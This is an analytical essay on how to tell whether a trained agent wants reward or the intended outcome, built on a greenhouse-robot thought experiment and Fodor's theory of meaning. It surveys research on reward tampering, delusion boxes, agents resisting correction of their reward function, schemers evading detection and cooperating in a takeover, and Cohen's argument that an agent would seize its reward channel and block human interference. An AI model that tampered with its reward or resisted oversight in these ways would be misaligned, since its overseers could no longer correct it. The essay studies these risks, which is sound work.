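Ward and colleagues illustrate the role of belief with a stock example from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but he is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted to kill his uncle and did, but he didn't intend to kill him by hitting the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

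The robot will eventually find out about the sensor, but how soon depends on what it has learned as well as what it wants. Suppose the reward agent estimates the chance that watering earns points by counting its rewarded and unrewarded waterings and adding one imaginary watering of each kind. After 98 rewarded waterings, its estimate is 99 in 100. Watering takes 0.2 of effort, so the agent keeps going until its estimate falls below 0.2, which takes 396 unrewarded waterings. If it had started with only 8 rewarded waterings, it would have stopped after 36 unrewarded ones. A robot that allowed for sudden breakdowns would stop sooner in both cases, and one that saw the loose wire would stop at once, even though all of these robots care about points equally.

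If training is still running, unrewarded waterings may also weaken an outcome agent's desire for plants, as in the earlier example in which it stopped after three. An observer who secretly disconnected the sensor and counted waterings could then mistake each robot for the other.

A cut in the world is more informative when the agent can see it. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and tries to collect a coin, normally at the right end. Ward and colleagues discuss experiments in which an agent trained on such levels ignored a coin placed directly in front of it and ran on to the end. They conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent to run right. Agents trained with coins in many different places went for the coin wherever it was. The coin was in plain view, although a network can receive an image without registering everything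 in it. Both candidate goals were things in the game, so the result doesn't show whether either agent wanted reward.

### Guaranteeing the result

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, on which an agent intends a result if guaranteeing it would remove the reason for acting, supplies a result instead of cutting it off. The exact definition shows why, for an agent with two goals, a cut may still have to come first. Let π be the plan that the agent follows, π′ some other plan it could have followed, and Y a set of results of π. The agent intends Y if

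expected value of π ≤ expected value of π′ with Y held as π would have left it,

and if no smaller set of results satisfies the inequality. (The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each result. A spy who lures submarines into minefields intends them to go east only when the mines are in the east.) The rule about smaller sets is there to exclude side effects. Someone who gives to charity for several reasons doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because adding the newsletter to the guaranteed results makes no difference.

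In the greenhouse, this rule can also exclude something the robot wants. For the outcome-leaning robot, with weights (0.6, 0.4), watering is worth 0.8. If the plant is guaranteed to get water anyway, the sensor will register the water and add a point, so standing idle is worth 1. The robot therefore intends the plant to have water. If only the point is guaranteed, standing idle is worth 0.4, which is less than 0.8. Guaranteeing both makes standing idle worth 1 again, but guaranteeing the water alone already does that, so the rule excludes the point and the robot doesn't intend to get points on this definition, although it wants them.

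The problem is that guaranteeing a wet plant also guarantees the point. Suppose the owner replaces the sensor in the pot with a meter on the robot's watering can, so that the point depends on the robot's pouring and no longer on whether the plant is wet. In everyday work, pouring still both wets the plant and earns the point. But guaranteeing either one no longer guarantees the other, so the definition sorts the robots correctly, provided that they know about the meter.

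| Robot (a, b) | Intends, with a sensor in the pot | Intends, with a meter on the can |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome agent (1, 0) | plant | plant |
| Outcome-leaning (0.6, 0.4) | plant | plant and point |
| Reward-leaning (0.4, 0.6) | plant | plant and point |
| Reward agent (0, 1) | plant, and also point | point |

Ward and colleagues tried the guarantee on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, by adding a sentence to the prompt. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model's answer was to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the answer recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the first answer was intended to get the user medical help. They also instructed the model to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but not when the user said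 "apple". These are single demonstrations, and small changes in wording can change a model's answers, so they illustrate the method better than they establish what GPT-4 intends.

### Who has a reason to tamper

Causal diagrams can help predict which agents would care about a given cut. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw a rectangle for the agent's decision, an octagon for what it is trying to maximize and circles for other things, with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, a program recommends how many calories someone should eat, and the octagon is that person's fitness. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the octagon. It can act on the incentive only if another chain leads from its decision to that thing.

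For the greenhouse's reward agent, the octagon is the total on the counter. Two chains lead to it from the robot's decision, one through the plant and the sensor and a shorter one through the lever. For the outcome agent, the octagon is the number of watered plants, and no arrow leads out of the counter. When the owner tosses a coin for each point, this adds an arrow from the counter to the bed that the robot can't reach, which gives the outcome agent a reason to press the lever. So if an agent seeks reward, and every chain from the reward to the octagon passes through the outcome, it seeks reward for the sake of the outcome. The test should therefore cut the arrow that leads out of the reward.

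*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to study agents that can interfere with whatever produces their reward. In the main example, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. One number sets the reward for a rock and another sets the reward for a diamond. Each number is either +1 or −1, and at first rocks wrongly earn more than diamonds. The agent can flip either number by standing on that number's square. If it visits the user's square, both numbers change to their intended values. The best plan depends on how the agent evaluates plans.

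| How the agent evaluates a plan | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it would receive at each later step | Sets both numbers to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behavior | Avoids the user and the numbers, and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, as if its later choices would follow that function too | Neither avoids the user nor touches the numbers, and ends up collecting diamonds |
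| By what it has learned about the reward function the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

Only an agent that evaluates plans by the reward it would receive changes the numbers. The agent that avoids the user wants rocks in the goal area, which is a state of the world. It still has a reason to control its reward function, because a corrected function would later make it stop collecting rocks. An experimenter who saw it avoid the user might mistake it for a reward agent, and one who saw only that it left the numbers alone might wrongly conclude that it wanted what the designers wanted.

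These predictions assume, among other things, that the reward function has no direct effect on the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail, for instance if an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. A similar failure occurs when the owner reads the counter and waters plants accordingly. They also stress that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

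The larger difficulty is that we need to know what the agent maximizes to draw its diagram, and with a trained network that is what we are trying to find out. We therefore have to give the agent a chance to tamper and infer from what it does which diagram fits.

### A cut that the agent makes itself

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau give the agent such a chance with a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to replace its input with anything it likes. If it programs the box to report full reward at every step, it has itself cut the link between outcome and reward. In the greenhouse, the box might be a switch that adds a point every minute and puts pictures of wet soil in front of the camera. This kind of test has a clear advantage over disconnecting a sensor, because the agent can't fail to notice a cut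 it has planned.

Ring and Orseau work out when an agent that maximizes reward will use the box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and let r be the average reward it expects if it has the box but doesn't use it, where 1 is the maximum. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes the agent gets full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and possibly sooner. If r is 0.5, it needs to be at most two-thirds sure that it has the box, and if r is 0.9, about 91% sure. An agent that already gets nearly full reward has little to gain from the box, so a task that yields little reward without it makes a better test.

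Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also uses the box. Its goal is a condition on its *observations*, and the value of reaching it halves with every step of delay. If faking the right observations saves three steps, even a 1 in 8 chance that the box exists is enough for the agent to use it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. Of the four agents Ring and Orseau compare, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from signals it has programmed itself.

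So giving an agent a goal other than reward doesn't guarantee that it will leave the box alone. The agent has to evaluate what it believes about the world, not what it will see. An outcome agent of this kind can predict that flipping the switch will make its camera show wet soil while the plants stay dry, so it will leave the switch alone. Everitt and colleagues credit Bill Hibbard with the proposal to base rewards on the agent's beliefs. As *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out, this works only if the agent's model of the world is accurate. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

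Using the box shows that an agent doesn't need the outcome to want reward, but not that reward is its final goal. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, a reward agent with a delusion box has the same best plan as an agent that wants only to preserve its own code. Once the box delivers full reward at every step, the agent can lose reward only by losing the code that operates the box.

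### What conflict trials leave out

Conflict trials also cut the link between outcome and reward, but they show only which of the two the agent wants more. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their grader gap is a relative measure too.

For the robot that chose between watering ferns and roses, the gap was 2*k*(*b* − *a*), where *a* is the strength of its wish to please the owner, *b* is the strength of its wish for points, and *k* is its decisiveness. Two equally decisive robots have the same gap if *b* − *a* is the same for both.

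Two further trials vary the owner's wishes and the points separately. In an outcome-only trial, the counter gives the same points for either plant, but the owner wants ferns watered in one copy of the greenhouse and roses in the other. The gap is then 2*ka*. In a reward-only trial, the owner doesn't mind which plants the robot waters, and only the points differ, so the gap is 2*kb*. With *k* set to 5, three different robots give the following results.

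| Wish to please the owner (*a*) | Wish for points (*b*) | Conflict gap | Outcome-only gap | Reward-only gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The conflict gap is the same for the robot in the top row, which doesn't care about the owner's wishes, and the robot in the bottom row, which cares about them a great deal.

The two extra trials also help with the problem that a gap can grow merely because training has made a model more decisive. Doubling *k* doubles both the outcome-only gap and the reward-only gap, so their ratio stays at *a*/*b*. A developer could compare this ratio at an early and a late checkpoint. If it had fallen, the model would have come to care more about reward relative to the outcome, however decisive it had become. (This assumes that the two wishes simply add up, which the conflict gap can check, since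 it should equal the reward-only gap minus the outcome-only gap.)

For a language model, an outcome-only trial would need documents describing a grader that ignores coding style and users who care about it. The documents would have to say explicitly that the grader ignores style, because belief transfer could otherwise lead the model to assume that the grader rewards what users want. Convincing a model that its grader ignores style would probably be easier than convincing it that it has no grader, since a model trained on thousands of graded tasks has good reason to expect one.

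Even with all three gaps, we wouldn't know why the robot wants points. An outcome agent that believes in the owner's coin would have a positive reward-only gap too.

### What the reward is wanted for

That depends on whether the robot is a terminal reward-seeker, which wants reward for its own sake, or an instrumental one, which wants reward as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues cite Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, among other work, when they describe the instrumental kind. Such an agent might seek reward to avoid modification, keep its options open or gain influence later.

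Good performance in training doesn't show whether an agent's goal concerns outcomes or reward. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, observe that some people expect powerful AIs to pursue reward for its own sake, others expect a mixture of tendencies that reward has shaped, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. People justify each prediction by arguing that an AI with that motivation would do well in training. Redwood Research gives one reason to take terminal reward-seeking seriously, which is that reward is a simple goal and an AI that wants it for its own sake doesn't have to reason about what reward is useful for.

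The difference matters for safety. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* compares AIs that want reward in the current episode (a single run of a task) with AIs whose ambitions extend beyond it. The paper treats the second kind as essentially schemers. They would probably cooperate with copies of themselves in a takeover and might evade detection. It considers the first kind more likely, but not obviously so.

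Telling terminal from instrumental reward-seeking requires cutting a different link, the one between the reward and whatever the agent wants it for. Højmark and colleagues note that an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep satisfying graders that can't affect anything it cares about. If it learned that its score would have no such effect, it should lose interest in the score, while a terminal reward-seeker should want it as much as before.

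If an agent loses interest in reward after this cut, that is good evidence that it wanted reward as a means, but an agent that stays interested may want reward either for itself or for a reason the experimenter missed. Suppose a robot doesn't want points for themselves but thinks that each one raises its chance of staying switched on by 0.3 and its chance of being put in charge of a second greenhouse by 0.2. If it values each of these outcomes at 1, pressing the lever is worth 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.4. When told that low scorers stay on too, the robot still presses, because pressing is still worth 0.1. An experimenter who had thought only of the fear of being switched off would wrongly call it a terminal reward-seeker. The robot stops only when it learns that the second greenhouse doesn't depend on points either.

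Cutting the wrong link can also make agents with different goals behave the same way. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that an AI might want high reinforcement on each individual action instead of high reward on the current episode. Suppose its developers tell it that its scores will no longer be used in training. An agent that was protecting itself from modification would lose its reason to score well, but so would an agent that wants reinforcement for itself, because the scores would no longer reinforce its actions. A better cut would keep the training and remove its consequences. For example, the developers could say that they will train a copy on the scores as usual and delete that copy the same evening.

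No experiment published in 2026 seems to have made this cut. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses the o3 model at the end of its capabilities training. It reports that many people dismissed the model as merely seeking reward on the current episode, but concludes "we can't tell what it is". Testing the model's honesty would be the traditional way to distinguish the two kinds of reward-seeking, but almost any interaction sets off long reasoning about what the environment is really for. Telling the model in a prompt that scores have no consequences would presumably set off the same reasoning. Planting the claim through documents might work better, though a model that knows how developers use scores might doubt it.

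Under the dependence test, an instrumental reward-seeker's goal is some state of the world rather than reward. That state is an outcome in the everyday sense, but it may not be the outcome the reward was meant to indicate. Showing that an agent wants reward only as a means is therefore not reassuring until we know what the agent wants the reward for.

### Edits that reach the motive

The most direct test would be to remove one disposition and check whether the other survives. In a similar experiment, reported by Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found internal activity in Claude Fable 5 that represents the grader, and pushing against it changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. This shows that the representation contributes to the behavior, but not whether the researchers had weakened the model's wish to please the grader or only its awareness that there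 was one. The drop in reward also doesn't show whether the model kept trying to do what users wanted.

A cut in motive can also be too wide. If an engineer damages the part that makes plans, the robot will stop pursuing both plants and points, and the two dispositions will look as though they depend on each other. The engineer can check for this by testing something else the robot normally does by planning, such as finding its charger. If the robot can't do that either, the cut has removed more than a motive.

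Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised a related objection to Fodor in 1994, which they summarize in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A carefully placed microelectrode or a dose of a hallucinogen could make the neurons for "X" fire, whatever connection those neurons have with dogs. If almost any brain event can be caused this way, almost every symbol has some cause that doesn't depend on the one that is supposed to give it its meaning, and Fodor's condition about other causes would rarely or never hold. The counterpart for goals is an engineer who changes the weights in an outcome agent's memory from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The robot now pursues points, and this pursuit doesn't depend on anything else it wants. An engineer could do the same to any robot, so it may seem that no robot's pursuit of reward depends on its pursuit of the outcome.

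The objection is less damaging for goals than for thoughts. An electrode that drives the robot's arm onto the lever doesn't give it a reward-directed disposition, because no belief about points makes it press. An edit to the weights does give it one, but the test concerns the agent as it is now. The robot wanted only plants before the edit and has two goals after it, and the test correctly gives this result. The mere possibility of an edit doesn't give the robot a second goal. The objection is harder for Fodor to answer, because a single jolt from an electrode would be an actual cause of "X" that doesn't depend on dogs, yet it shouldn't stop the symbol from meaning dog. It is much more plausible that stimulation can change what an animal wants. Everitt and colleagues recall experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains and became so addicted that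 they forgot to eat and sleep.

In practice, though, the objection applies to training a model on documents, because this changes the model's weights, much as the engineer changed the robot's. Højmark and colleagues adjusted all the weights of the o3 checkpoints, and they acknowledge that the result is a new model while their conclusions are about the original. They assume that the documents changed only the targeted beliefs. They have some evidence for this, since the documents never show a model acting on the preferences, but they didn't compare the original and retrained models on a broad set of unrelated tasks.

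Comparing two copies with opposite beliefs cancels out a model's habits, but not a change in motive caused by the documents that instill those beliefs. Suppose a robot wants points and wants to please its owner equally, at 0.5 each, so its true gap is zero. Both copies then read thousands of pages about how the counter works, and the reading raises their wish for points to 0.6. With *k* at 5, the measured gap is 1, and all of it comes from the measurement. Responding to a similar worry, Højmark and colleagues argue that differences between sets of documents can't explain changes from one checkpoint to another. This is right if the reading affects every checkpoint equally. If it strengthens a late checkpoint's wish for reward more than an early one's, the gap will grow even if the two originals wanted reward equally.

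Changing a prompt doesn't change the weights, but it can have the same double effect. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. If we treat the added sentence as a guarantee that the user already knows how, and apply the definition mechanically, we conclude that the model originally aimed to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the sentence changed a belief that nobody meant to change. Or it may have known all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful, in which case the sentence changed the motive. Both explanations fit the model's two answers,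 so those answers can't show which is right.

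## Whether the reward signal displaces the outcome as what the goal is about

Even a perfectly clean cut may not show that the robot's goal is about watered plants. The point on the counter comes between the watered plant and whatever the watering changes inside the robot, as an image on the retina comes between a dog and the thought of a dog. The distality problem is to explain why the thought is about the dog, the remote cause, and not the image, the nearer one. This is awkward for Fodor because asymmetric dependence seems to favor the nearer cause. If it does, any goal that an agent learns from reward may turn out to be about reward.

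### One image and one number

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty, which Fodor himself discussed in 1990, with a deliberately unrealistic case. Suppose dogs cause "X" only by producing one particular image on the retina. The connection between dogs and "X" then has two links, from dog to image and from image to "X", and we can break either.

- If the image no longer caused "X", dogs would no longer cause it either. The dog connection therefore depends on the image connection.
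- If dogs came to look different, they would no longer produce the image or cause "X", but the image still would. The image connection therefore doesn't depend on the dog connection.

This dependence is asymmetric, and it holds at a single time, since it has nothing to do with how the thinker learned the symbol. There is also a law that the image causes "X". So "X" meets all three of Fodor's conditions and means the image.

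The verdict about foxes also depends on how the link between dogs and "X" is broken. If the look of a dog no longer caused "X", dogs and foxes would both stop causing it, as Fodor needs. But if every dog's appearance changed, dogs would stop causing "X" while a fox at dusk would go on causing it, because it would still look the way dogs used to look. Fodor has to explain why only the first way of breaking the link counts.

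In the agent's case, the outcome takes the place of the dog, reward takes the place of the image, and "X" becomes the agent's valuing state, the internal state that registers that things have gone well. Suppose a watered plant produces this state in the robot only through the counter. If points no longer produced the state, watered plants wouldn't either, but points from the lever would still produce it if someone disconnected the sensor in the pot. So the valuing state is about points, and the robot's goal seems to be points too. The argument from training history has the same conclusion, but this one relies only on how the robot works now.

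### Many images

*Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) attributes to Fodor two arguments that his theory doesn't make symbols mean sensory stimulations, and disputes both. The reply usually associated with him is that we perceive dogs in many ways, by seeing them from the front or the side, hearing them and smelling them. No single image is necessary, so the connection between dogs and the symbol "dog" doesn't depend on any one of them.

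| What we break | If dogs produce one image | If dogs produce many images |
|---|---|---|
| The link from one image to "X" | Dogs stop causing "X" | Dogs still cause "X" |
| Every link from dogs to images | The image would still cause "X" | The images would still cause "X" |
| What "X" means on Fodor's conditions | The image | Nothing |

The bottom right-hand cell shows the rejoinder. The law by which dogs cause the symbol no longer depends on the law for any one image, but the laws for the images don't depend on the law for dogs either, and the law for a doggish look doesn't depend on the law for a doggish sound. According to the encyclopedia, there is then no "fundamental" law on which all the others depend. Almost everything we think about reaches us through the senses, so Fodor's conditions would rarely give a symbol any meaning.

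One could also treat all the images as one long disjunction. If none of the images caused "X", dogs wouldn't cause it, but the images would still cause "X" if dogs stopped producing them. The original reasoning then implies that "X" means "this look or that look or this bark", and so on.

In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson defends Dretske's answer that no fixed list of signs can be what a creature represents if it keeps learning new ones. His example is a kangaroo rat that recognizes rattlesnakes by sight and sound and can learn to recognize them by smell. Garson accepts that only a finite list of signs can trigger the rat's internal state at any one time, but he replies that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs the rat learns, rather than to the signs on the current list.

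Fodor can't easily use this answer, because he gave up appeals to function and the dependence in his theory has to hold at a single time, when the list of signs is finite. He could perhaps count the rat's ability to learn new signs as one of its present dispositions. If today's signs all stopped working, the rat could still learn to recognize snakes by others. "Snake" would then be more than a name for the list, but this stretches the idea of dependence at a single time.

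Statistics don't solve the problem either. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examine eight theories on which meaning depends only on causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Some can explain why a symbol means "dog" rather than "dog or fox", and some can explain why it means "dog" rather than "image of a dog", but none can explain both. On one of the eight, a symbol means whatever makes it most likely to occur. If dogs set off "X" 90% of the time and foxes 20%, then "X" means "dog" rather than "dog or fox". But suppose the robot's valuing state occurs after 90% of points and never without one, and 95% of waterings earn a point. The state then follows only 85.5% of waterings, so on this theory it is about the point rather than the watering. A remote cause that works entirely through a nearer one can't make the state more likely than the nearer one does.

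An agent that learns its goal from reward really does have a single channel, whereas the single image in the dog case is a simplification. The robot may have many ways of recognizing a wet plant, but only the number on the counter affects what it learns to value. More graders wouldn't help if the designers summed their scores, because the total would then be the single channel. With only one channel, the robot is in no better position than Dretske's bacteria, which have only their magnets to guide them.

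### After the rewards stop

The objection is much weaker once training is over. A trained model often receives no reward while people are using it, so reward is no longer a causal step between the outcome and the model's valuing state. Suppose the greenhouse's owner switches off the training procedure and removes the counter. If a wet plant still produces the robot's valuing state, through its color or smell, that state can't depend on points now, even though the robot wouldn't have developed it without receiving points in training.

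As *Reward Function Design* explains, an agent that makes complex plans generally evaluates them with a learned value function, its own estimate of how good a plan is, rather than with the reward function itself. Training shapes this estimate to approximate reward, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations. A trained model still isn't necessarily an outcome agent, because its estimate may track points. A reward agent could keep working after the points counter was removed because it wrongly believed the counter was still there.

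Without the counter, the closest alternative to the plant as the object of the goal is the camera image. It is easier to tell which of these a goal is about than which a simple perceptual thought is about, because a planning agent can have separate beliefs about the plant and the image. That is why the outcome agent doesn't flip the switch that makes its camera show wet soil, while a robot that wanted the pictures would. We can therefore use the dependence test to distinguish the two goals, as long as the robot's beliefs about plants really are about plants.

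That assumption needs its own defense, because the intermediary objection also applies to beliefs. Garson discusses the philosopher Peter Schulte's proposal that a perception is about the remote object when a "constancy mechanism" produces it, meaning a mechanism that gives the same result from very different sensory input. For example, a sheet of paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. A network that recognizes wet soil at noon and at dusk, from quite different pixel patterns, does something similar. Schulte still has to rule out that the perception is about the disjunction of all those patterns, and he does so by preferring the least disjunctive cause. Garson thinks this is ad hoc.

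### An agent that learns its goal from reward

The distality problem becomes practical for agents that never stop learning from reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealized agent whose observations inform it about its goal. They find that it can never separate "the message from the referent". If we send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied us, and no observation can refute this.

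In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as reward. Since the number on the box is correct, any problem must come from how it reaches the agent.

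The agent can explain its rewards in two ways. On the distal hypothesis, its reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, its reward equals the number that the camera sees. (Cohen took the names from the philosophical problem.) Both hypotheses fit every reward so far, provided that nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. The argument that the agent will interfere with its reward rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

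1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias toward the distal hypothesis.
4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is possible and costs little, whichever hypothesis is true.
5. If we can't find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough actions available can probably do it.
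6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game, if winning is possible.

Given the first four assumptions, the agent runs an experiment, such as holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, not the one on the box, so it gives up the distal hypothesis. Its best plan is then to control what the camera sees for as long as possible and prevent anyone from interfering. The fifth assumption implies that some way of doing this probably exists, and the sixth that people probably couldn't stop the agent. Cohen expects such an agent to use all the energy it can get to protect its reward, leaving none for growing food.

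Whether the agent should run the experiment depends on how probable it thinks the proximal hypothesis is and how far ahead it looks. Suppose it now gets 0.8 a day, could get 1 a day with its own sheet of paper if the proximal hypothesis is true, and loses one day's reward by testing. If it assigns that hypothesis probability *p* and has *N* days left after the test, its expected gain from testing is 0.2*pN* − 0.8. If *p* is 0.01, the agent should test when it has more than 400 days left, but if *p* is one in a million, it would need about 11,000 years. An agent that looks only five days past the test should run it only if *p* is above 0.8, which is why Cohen regards short-sighted agents as one way to avoid the problem.

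Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for some agents. For a program that has only ever seen chessboards, the simplest explanation for its rewards is that they come from winning at chess. The alternative, that it is on a planet where a computer simulates chess and a memory cell records who won, is so much more complicated that the program should ignore it. But he thinks an agent doing useful work in the world would already know about computers and cameras, so the proximal hypothesis would add little complexity.

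### What the experiment changes

By the dependence test, the agent in Cohen's example wanted reward before it held up the paper. It tried to raise the number on the box because it thought its reward came from there. If it stopped seeking reward, it would lose interest in the box, but when it learns that reward comes from the camera, it loses interest in the box and keeps seeking reward. The experiment therefore corrects the agent's belief about how to get reward and doesn't replace a goal of improving the world, which the agent never had.

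Cohen doesn't think this distinction matters much. In the interview, he says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent, if it is convinced that winning brings reward. But the descriptions imply different behavior if the agent gets evidence that reward comes from somewhere else. The first agent would give up chess, while the second would keep playing. The descriptions match only if the agent is so certain that no evidence could change its mind. Cohen's argument is strong for agents that treat reward as continuing evidence of what to pursue, and the dispute is over whether advanced trained agents will do that.

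The main reason to doubt that reward displaces the outcome is Alex Turner's view that reward shapes an agent without becoming what it wants. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. It can do well only by using the first few attempts to find out what raises the score and then deliberately raising it. His opponents answer that people do well at new games by starting with prior ideas about what counts as success and adjusting them to each game. Cohen thinks this amounts to the same strategy, and that an agent that finds it effective in games would find it effective elsewhere.

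The example shows that a capable agent must be *able* to pursue a score it has only just discovered, but not that it wants the score for its own sake or wants anything similar outside the game. A person can try hard to win a new board game and lose interest in the points when dinner is ready. In tasks where wanting the outcome and wanting the reward work equally well, training gives no advantage to wanting the reward. Cohen's argument therefore holds only if such tasks are uncommon or if wanting the reward spreads to them from other tasks.

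Turner and others point out that people don't generally devote their lives to maximizing dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Cohen answers that people aren't pure reinforcement learners, because they have many desires that no reward taught them, such as sexual attraction. This weakens the comparison with people as evidence about AI. But an agent that begins as a language model isn't a pure reinforcement learner either, since it has learned from a great deal of human writing before it receives any reward.

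A commenter on Cohen's essay gives another human example, a monk who realizes that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation and that taking them would make him want more. He may refuse them for that reason, because he cares about other things, such as seeing people smile. So an agent can understand the proximal hypothesis and still decline to run the experiment. Cohen's second assumption doesn't rule this out if the monk already has a goal by which to judge the change. Refusing would be irrational only for someone who was relying on the narcotics to find out what to want.

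### Teaching the difference, or withholding the reward

An interviewer suggested to Cohen that developers could hold up the sheet of paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count, perhaps by pressing a button that marks a reward as false. Cohen replied that the proximal hypothesis would survive with a slight change, because the agent could suppose that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Each such lesson makes the hypothesis more complicated, though, and enough of them might make it too implausible for the agent to consider. Cohen would like people to investigate this.

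In his essay, he discusses an agent that knows it will never see another reward. It can't test the two hypotheses, because they no longer differ in any prediction it could observe. He argues that the rational plan is to pursue an average of the two goals, weighted by how likely each hypothesis is. In the magic-box case, the agent would put a 1 in front of the camera and protect it, while also making the world better.

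A greenhouse robot that is 70% sure its goal is watered plants and 30% sure its goal is points would be easy to mistake for a mixed agent with weights of (0.7, 0.3). Both would value watering without points at 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and pressing the lever at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Because the robot would water even when it earned no points, and press the lever even though that waters no plants, the dependence test would assign it two goals. But if the owner convinced it that the points had only ever been a way to tell it about the plants, it would stop pressing the lever, while the mixed agent would accept this and keep pressing. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary what the robot believes about its own goal, as well as what it believes about plants and points.

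Cohen doubts that developers will give up the benefits of continual learning, so he doesn't expect many agents to stop seeing reward. He is somewhat more hopeful about language models that receive reward but are penalized for straying from what a person would write. These can still go wrong, because a model that can't confidently predict how a person would reply has to give some probability to many odd replies, and strong training on reward can select the oddest.

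### When the agent can't tell the difference

These agents can all distinguish reward from outcome, but the robot with no camera can't, because it has one internal signal for both "the plant is wet" and "the counter went up". The dependence test therefore can't determine which of the two its goal is about. Similarly, Fodor's conditions gave no meaning to the symbol for jade while nobody could tell jadeite from nephrite. Philosophers raise the same difficulty with XYZ, an imaginary liquid that nobody can tell apart from water.

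People who admired jade before chemists told its minerals apart were surely thinking about something, so the lack of a verdict counts against Fodor's conditions as an account of thoughts, or at least shows how little they cover. It is less of a problem for goals. Nothing the robot would do, in any situation it can recognize, favors the plant over the point, so there may be no fact for the test to miss. We can still say that the robot wants the event it detects, without saying which half of the event it wants.

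A robot can have a perfect record of plants and points occurring together without being in this state. If it has a camera, it may have separate signals for the plant and the point and attach all its value to one of them, even though it has never had to choose between them. The test then has a definite answer that nobody has observed yet. Both kinds of robot would have the same history and behave the same way every day, but only the one that values a single signal already has a goal that a conflict trial could uncover.

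### Does the first choice reveal a goal or create one?

Suppose the robot with one signal gets a camera and learns that a plant can be wet without the counter going up. In its first conflict trial, it waters the plant. No published work seems to discuss whether this choice shows what the robot wanted all along, so the arguments on both sides are inferences from similar cases.

The robot's choice of the plant arguably reveals a desire it already had, because the robot only learned something and nobody gave it a new desire. Suppose two women own jade bracelets and learn that theirs are nephrite, the cheaper mineral. One sells hers and the other keeps hers because she likes the color. We would naturally say that the first had valued her bracelet as an investment and the second for its looks, even though neither had considered the difference. The robot may have had similar attachments. If it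 had used its one signal to predict which plants would wilt, but never to predict anything about the counter, that would be some reason to say it had wanted wet plants.

The case for creating starts from how the robot learns the difference. Before the camera was added, the robot attached a value of 1 to its only signal. If an engineer left that signal connected to the counter and added a new one for the camera, with a value of 0, the robot would press the lever. If the engineer instead connected the old signal to the camera and the new one to the counter, the robot would water the plant. The wiring therefore determines which goal the robot ends up with. One could object that the first arrangement is more faithful, because the old signal always came from the counter. But this assumes that a state is about its nearest cause, which the intermediary objection was supposed to prove.

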